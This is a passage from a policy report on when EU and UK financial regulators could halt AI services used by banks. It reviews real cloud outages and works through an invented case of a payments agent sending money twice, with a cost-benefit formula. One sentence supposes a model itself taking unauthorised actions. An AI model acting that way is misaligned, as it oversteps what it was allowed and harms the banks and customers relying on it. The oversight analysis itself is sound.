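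Deciding whether to halt a model means weighing the chance of an attack, which the safety authority is better placed to estimate, against the harm a halt would cause, which the finance regulators are better placed to estimate. Neither can do this well alone, which is a good reason to require the safety authority to consult the finance regulators, even if the law gave it only an hour to do so and let it make the final decision. Officials would need to prepare beforehand, because a finance regulator could not answer within an hour if it first had to find out which banks used the model.

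Whether banks should keep access during a halt depends on what is wrong with the model. If the danger is criminals misusing it, an authority could block the public but keep the service running for banks whose staff and uses the authority has checked. In June, the US government similarly let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 before it lifted the controls entirely. If the model itself is behaving dangerously, for example by taking unauthorised actions, exempting banks would leave it running where it could do some of the greatest harm.

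A fast halt would be much easier to accept if banks could manage without the model. Bailey says the Bank is considering whether important systems need a "stand-in facility" that could deliver a minimum level of service. Breeden mentions another option, based on Ukraine's Power Banking programme, in which one institution takes over another's basic functions during a disruption. For an AI halt, the institution stepping in would need to use a different model or none, because otherwise both institutions would lose the service at once.

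## Acting during an incident: a worked case

The closest real examples to a sudden halt of an AI service are three technology outages that hit banks between July 2024 and October 2026. Neither the EU nor the UK had designated any provider as critical when the first two occurred. The third hit Google Cloud after the EU and the UK had both designated it, and the regulators responded by asking the company questions.

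### Two outages before the first designations

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed its customers' Windows computers. It affected 8.5 million machines worldwide and cost the banking industry an estimated $1.15 billion, according to TechRadar's *UK finance regulator wants businesses to better prepare for IT meltdowns* (2024). In Britain, withdrawals through the cash machine network Link spiked that morning, according to FStech's *FCA tells financial firms to increase operational resilience after CrowdStrike chaos*. But the FCA's own review, *CrowdStrike outage*, found minimal harm to consumers.

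The FCA learned about the effects by talking to financial firms during the outage. The firms' notifications varied widely in speed and completeness. Some affected firms also provided services to other regulated firms, which spread the disruption. Firms that had already mapped their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, could quickly work out how exposed they were.

Afterwards the FCA suggested that firms release updates to one group of users at a time. This would help with an AI model too. If only 5% of customers have the new version when somebody finds a fault, the provider can withdraw it from them without affecting anyone else.

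The second outage began at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025, around eight in the morning UK time. The fault started in a cluster of data centres in northern Virginia and affected more than 80 Amazon services, according to w.media's *AWS outage raises concerns in UK*. Financial Institutions News reports that British customers lost access to some of Lloyds Banking Group's online services, the London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the tax authority's website.

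In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Amazon Web Services*, a peer asked whether the affected British organisations had known that their data was in America. The minister answered that most of them knew Amazon had a large share of the market, which did not address where their data was. A bank can know who its provider is without knowing that a service in London depends on a data centre in Virginia.

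Parliament's Treasury Committee wrote to the Treasury the same day, according to Vixio's *MPs Press UK Treasury On Delays To Critical Third Parties Regime* (2025). The MPs asked why the Treasury had not designated Amazon or any other major technology firm, The Independent reported. The Treasury had been able to do so since January. The regulators could question Lloyds about the outage, but because the Treasury had not designated Amazon, they had no power under the new regime to question it.

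### The Google Cloud outage of October 2026

Exactly a year later, shortly after seven in the morning, one of Google Cloud's three London zones lost power. Neiss (2026), in *Google Cloud*, summarises the company's later investigation. The zone normally had two separate power supplies, but engineers had disconnected one for repairs. When a cable on the other supply failed, the control system still detected voltage on the disconnected line, so it did not start the generators. A backup controller failed in the same way because it ran the same logic. Two AI agents built on the same model could fail together for a similar reason.

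Power returned at 8:20, but storage systems had to recover before Google could restart the services that relied on them. Google began accepting requests again at 11:45, and by 13:08 it had 99.5% of customers' virtual machines running. Other accounts put the end later. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* gives a total of about eight hours, and *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026) reports that the digital bank Revolut was still having some problems at 17:00.

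Revolut's UK customers, who number about 13 million, had trouble logging in, paying by card and withdrawing cash, according to CNA's *Europe's financial regulators query Google over cloud outage that hit banks*. Lloyds and HSBC also confirmed that customers had difficulties, as Khaleej Times' *UK power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupts Revolut banking* (2026) reports. The outage also disrupted the video system that courts in England and Wales use for remote hearings.

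Anyone relying on Google's public updates that morning would have learned very little. The earliest entry in Google Cloud's incident log, *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026), is from 9:35 UK time, almost two and a half hours after the trouble began, and gives no cause or workaround. Google first mentioned a power problem at 12:12, nearly four hours after the power had come back. It may have told the regulators sooner in private.

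The EBA contacted Google to find out how the outage might affect EU financial firms, and the FCA said it was engaging with the company. The Bank of England declined to comment to Reuters, though ITPro reports that the Bank's PRA had asked for more information. The Treasury Committee wrote to the Bank and the FCA about their response and the financial harm. None of these reports mentions a regulator issuing a direction. The regulators had said they would spend the first year understanding the risks rather than enforcing the rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Banking Outages Put Big Tech in the Spotlight* (2026). It's also hard to see what they could usefully have ordered, since Google was already trying to restore the service.

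The outage is more informative about backup plans. Neiss reports that customers moving their work out of the failed zone partly overwhelmed the zones still running. Some requests also failed because they depended on catalogue services in the failed zone. If a regulator halted an AI model, hundreds of banks might switch to the same alternative within minutes, and each bank would probably have tested the switch only on its own.

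On 28 October the Chancellor wrote to the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, asking it to consider the risks from AI agents and to monitor the CTP regime, including the risk of many firms relying on the same suppliers (The Legal 500, *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee*, 2026).

### Who tells whom in an emergency

In the EU, a financial firm reports a major incident to its competent authority, which passes the details to the ESAs and other authorities. DORA's reporting deadlines apply to financial firms but not to CTPPs, so the Lead Overseer may itself have to contact the provider, as the EBA did in October.

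For an incident that could threaten financial stability, the EU has a separate arrangement, the European Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework. It brings financial authorities together to share information and coordinate their response, but it doesn't give them a new power to halt a service. In 2025, according to the European Supervisory Authorities, its members agreed a crisis protocol, listed the EU's other crisis arrangements and set up a way to exchange intelligence about cyber incidents.

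In the UK, a critical third party (CTP) must report major incidents to the regulators and stay in contact with the firms that rely on it. In 2023, the regulators proposed that CTPs notify both regulators and firms immediately, according to Tech Monitor's *More oversight needed for the banking sector's cloud arrangements, say UK regulators*.

The Bank, the PRA, the FCA and the Treasury coordinate through a standing procedure called the Authorities' Response Framework, and the National Cyber Security Centre supplies threat intelligence and technical advice. When the Treasury Committee asked who was in the lead on AI-related cyber risks to finance, Bailey answered that cyber resilience was "inherently a shared responsibility". Responsibility can reasonably be shared during preparation, but somebody has to decide in an emergency. The law helps a little by letting any one of the three regulators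 give a direction after consulting the other two.

The regulators have few past AI incidents to learn from. The FCA's *Information on third-party and cloud service incidents* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, reports 1,421 third-party incidents since 2021, 64 of them involving cloud providers. The FCA could not tell how many involved AI services without going through the records by hand.

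The ESAs and the UK regulators signed a memorandum of understanding on 12 January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2026), it lets them share incident reports, call emergency meetings and tell each other about enforcement, including action to suspend a service. They use secure channels and named contacts, which should save time in the first hours of an incident. The memorandum mostly covers providers that both sides have designated, such as Google Cloud. The authorities share information about other providers, including an AI developer that neither side has designated, only where they consider it necessary.

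American regulators can also examine technology companies. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, the federal banking agencies can examine and regulate certain kinds of work that a bank hires another company to do, as if the bank were doing it itself. The Act requires no designation, so in principle the agencies could examine an AI developer with a single bank customer. Since 2022 American banks have also had to report serious computer incidents within 36 hours of recognising them. Because the developer's engineers will often be in the United States, a European regulator may want the results of an American examination, which it could request but has no right to receive.

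### What authorities have practised

Members of the European Supervisory Authorities' framework took part in two tests in 2025, one of the connections between them and one of how they reacted. Such tests matter because an emergency meeting needs working contacts, but the authorities do not report having simulated the loss of a cloud or AI service.

Bailey wrote in July 2026 that the Bank of England was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests, including the stress tests that cover the whole financial system. He expected the tests to give more weight to disruption that hits many firms at once. He also wanted to consider whether current coordination arrangements would be good enough if AI left less time to contain an incident.

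The most useful exercise would require many banks to stop using the same model on the same morning and switch to the backups in their plans. It might also show how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one. Scott Dawson, who runs the payments company DECTA UK, raised that question after the Google outage, ITPro reports.

### An invented case: a payments agent sends money twice

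The companies, events and figures in this case are invented, but the legal powers are real. It is set in May 2027, when the UK's new reporting rules for financial firms are in force.

An AI developer sells an agent that decides whether to release, hold or return payments. The developer has 400 customers in finance, 300 in the EU and 100 in the UK. Of these, 320 buy the agent through a cloud company that both the EU and the UK have designated, and the Treasury has listed the agent among that company's systemic services. The other 80 (60 in the EU and 20 in the UK) buy it directly from the developer, which nobody has designated. Hospitals and retailers also use the agent to pay their suppliers.

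A new version goes live at 9 a.m. London time on a Tuesday. It sometimes treats a slow payment as failed and sends the money again.

#### The first hour

At 9:40, staff at a bank in Munich notice that 60 payments have gone out twice. They suspect their own software. To be safe, they stop the agent from releasing payments, which they can do without asking anybody.

No authority knows about this yet. The bank has not decided whether the incident is major, so DORA's four-hour deadline for notifying its supervisor has not started. Even if the bank telephoned its supervisor immediately, a few dozen duplicates at one bank would not justify stopping an agent at 400 firms, since the problem might well be a mistake in how the Munich bank had set up the agent.

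#### The fourth hour

By one o'clock, banks in Munich, Dublin and Manchester have each reported duplicate payments. The German and Irish supervisors each know about only one bank until the ESAs combine the reports. The cloud company has received complaints from all three banks and tells the UK regulators that the banks are all running the new version. The UK regulators pass this on to the ESAs and ask for an emergency meeting.

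The Lead Overseer asks the cloud company how many EU financial firms have the new version. The company could decline because this is only a simple request, but it answers that all 240 of its EU financial customers do. Nobody has a complete list of the 60 EU firms that buy directly from the developer. The supervisors can search the registers of information, but some of those firms signed their contracts this year, too late for the latest collection.

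The authorities now have to estimate how likely the fault is to be systemic, meaning it could cause heavy losses across most of the 400 firms. Before the reports came in, they would have put the chance at 1%. They think the chance of getting three matching reports by lunchtime is 60% if the fault is systemic and 5% if it isn't.

Out of 10,000 mornings like this one, the fault would be systemic on 100, and 60 of those would produce three matching reports. Of the 9,900 mornings without a systemic fault, 495 would also produce three matching reports, by coincidence. The fault would therefore be systemic on 60 of the 555 mornings with three matching reports, or about 11%. The reports raise the probability of a systemic fault from 1% to about 11%, but the odds are still about eight to one against it.

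### Choosing between a blanket halt, a partial halt and no halt

The authorities could stop the agent for everyone, return financial firms to the previous version, or leave the agent running while engineers investigate. A simple way to compare these is to say that a halt is better than doing nothing if

p × L × r > C

where p is the chance that the fault is systemic, L is the loss if it is systemic and nobody acts, r is the share of that loss a halt would prevent, and C is the harm the halt itself would do.

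Suppose L is £4 billion. A blanket halt would prevent only 80% of this (r = 0.8), because some duplicates have already gone out. It would also do £300 million of harm by delaying payments. A partial halt would prevent 60% (r = 0.6) but do only £40 million of harm, since firms would still have a working agent. The table gives the expected saving from each halt, net of this harm.

| Chance that the fault is systemic | Partial halt | Blanket halt | Best choice |
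|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −£16 million | −£268 million | No halt |
| 11% | £224 million | £52 million | Partial halt |
| 32.5% | £740 million | £740 million | Either |
| 60% | £1,400 million | £1,620 million | Blanket halt |

A partial halt is worth its cost once p passes about 1.7% (£40 million divided by £2.4 billion, which is 60% of the £4 billion loss). A blanket halt is worth its cost once p passes about 9.4%. However, it does £260 million more harm than a partial halt and prevents a further 20% of the loss, or £800 million, if the fault is systemic, so it is the better choice only when p is above 32.5% (260 divided by 800). At 11%, the authorities should choose the partial halt.

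#### If the estimate of the harm is wrong

The £300 million is probably the weakest figure in the calculation. The regulators would have to guess how long each bank could manage without the agent, and they know even less about hospitals and retailers. Every £80 million they add to the estimated harm of a blanket halt raises the threshold for choosing it by ten percentage points.

Suppose the true harm is £700 million, because hospitals can't pay their suppliers either. The switching point rises from 32.5% to 82.5%. At a 60% chance, a regulator still using 32.5% would order a blanket halt and save £1,220 million on average, which is £180 million less than the £1,400 million a partial halt would have saved.

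The regulator could also overestimate the harm from a blanket halt. If most banks had a tested replacement ready and the true harm was only £100 million, a blanket halt would be the better choice from 7.5%. At 11%, a partial halt would then be the wrong choice, though only by £28 million. Better backups therefore make a blanket halt easier to justify. According to Neely, the British bank Monzo has built a completely separate backup bank for outages like Google's. Firms with something similar could lose an AI agent with much less harm to their customers.

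At 11%, the partial halt is already the best choice, and the case for it would be even stronger if the regulators had underestimated the harm from a blanket halt. They would therefore do better to spend the afternoon checking that the previous version works than refining that estimate.

### From the first afternoon to the thirtieth day

#### The rest of the first day

The FCA consults the Bank and the PRA by phone. At 2:15 it directs the cloud company to return its 80 UK financial customers to the previous version immediately. The company has kept that version running, so the change takes less than an hour. Staff at the banks then have to check every payment the agent was handling when the change happened.

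The EU authorities cannot give the cloud company a similar order. The company chooses to withdraw the new version from its EU customers as well, because it would struggle to explain to a bank in Dublin why it was still supplying a version it had withdrawn in London. If it had refused, the competent authorities would have had to use their ordinary powers over each bank separately.

This leaves the 80 firms that buy directly from the developer. The PRA and the FCA tell those in the UK to stop using the new version. EU supervisors find 45 of their 60 by searching the registers and phoning around. The developer could reach all of them with one email, but no finance regulator has the power to make it do so. It sends the email at seven in the evening, after finishing its own tests. By then, the remaining 15 EU firms have used the faulty version for ten hours.

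#### The third day

On Thursday engineers find that the previous version also sends money twice, though less often. The fault is in the software that connects the agent to banks' payment systems, which both versions use. The authorities now put the chance of a systemic fault at 60%. They expect the partial halt to prevent only 30% of the loss instead of 60%. That lowers the partial halt's expected saving to £680 million, against £1,620 million for a blanket halt. Even if the blanket halt did £700 million of harm, it would still save £1,220 million, so the authorities no longer need an exact figure for that harm.

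The UK regulators can direct the cloud company to stop the agent for UK financial firms the same day. It is unclear whether they could also order it to stop serving hospitals, so they leave hospitals out of the direction and share their findings with the company. The company then stops the agent for all its customers, because its hospital customers are also paying suppliers twice. Its immunity from damages claims may not cover this wider stop. A few hours later, the developer stops the agent for its direct customers too.

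The Lead Overseer would probably need at least a month to issue a recommendation. In the meantime, the ECB calls the largest banks and national authorities contact the rest. Most of the banks have already switched the agent off. The European Commission's power to restrict a general-purpose AI model is of little use here, because the model works properly and the fault is in the connecting software.

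About 250 firms try to move to a rival agent in the same cloud company's catalogue. The rival agent slows down under the load, much as the remaining London zones did in October 2026. Once the Treasury has agreed, the UK regulators could direct the cloud company to prioritise firms that process urgent payments, such as wages and benefits.

#### The thirtieth day

The developer repairs the connecting software on day 9. The cloud company brings customers back in groups, starting with 20 firms that have agreed to compare every decision with a human check. By day 16 all its customers can use the agent again, and the UK regulators revoke their direction.

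On day 30, the authorities still don't know the total loss. EU firms are only just finishing their final incident reports, and many UK firms are still working on theirs. Some customers who were paid twice have spent the money.

The service has been running again for two weeks, and the Lead Overseer has not yet issued a recommendation. It has begun an investigation and may soon recommend that the cloud company release new versions in stages. The UK regulators are examining whether the company tested the update properly. They could direct it to keep older versions available and to test the connecting software separately, but banning a repaired service would make little sense. The UK regulators and the ESAs share their conclusions about the incident under the memorandum.

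### What the formula leaves out

The authorities can start with a partial halt and extend it if the fault turns out to be systemic, an option the formula leaves out because it assumes a single decision. If p is 40%, an immediate blanket halt would save £980 million on average, and a partial halt alone would save £920 million. Suppose instead that the authorities order a partial halt, learn within a day whether the fault is systemic, and order a blanket halt only if it is. The delay means they prevent 75% of the loss instead of 80%, but they save £1,040 million on average because they avoid the £300 million of harm whenever the fault turns out to be minor.

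This favours starting small even somewhat above the 32.5% threshold. But that depends on the tests being quick and the loss not happening all at once. If the agent were sending large payments to criminals instead of duplicating ordinary ones, most of the money could be gone before the test results came back, and an immediate blanket halt would be safer.

The formula also adds up everyone's losses regardless of who bears them. A delay that costs millions of shoppers £300 million in total is an annoyance, but the same sum in late wages could leave people unable to pay their rent. Averages also hide extreme outcomes. If duplicate payments made customers doubt their bank's records, withdrawals could do far more damage than the £4 billion in the example. A regulator might reasonably accept a halt that costs more than it saves on average to avoid such withdrawals.

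A halt also keeps doing harm after it ends, much as Google's customers waited hours after the power came back. Banks restarting an AI agent would have to sort out unfinished tasks, and many would want to test the repaired version first. An estimate of C would therefore be too low if it covered only the hours when the agent was switched off.

Finally, the formula assumes that somebody can carry out the best choice. In this case, the EU authorities needed the cloud company's cooperation for both halts, and on the first day only the developer could reach the 15 firms that supervisors had not found.
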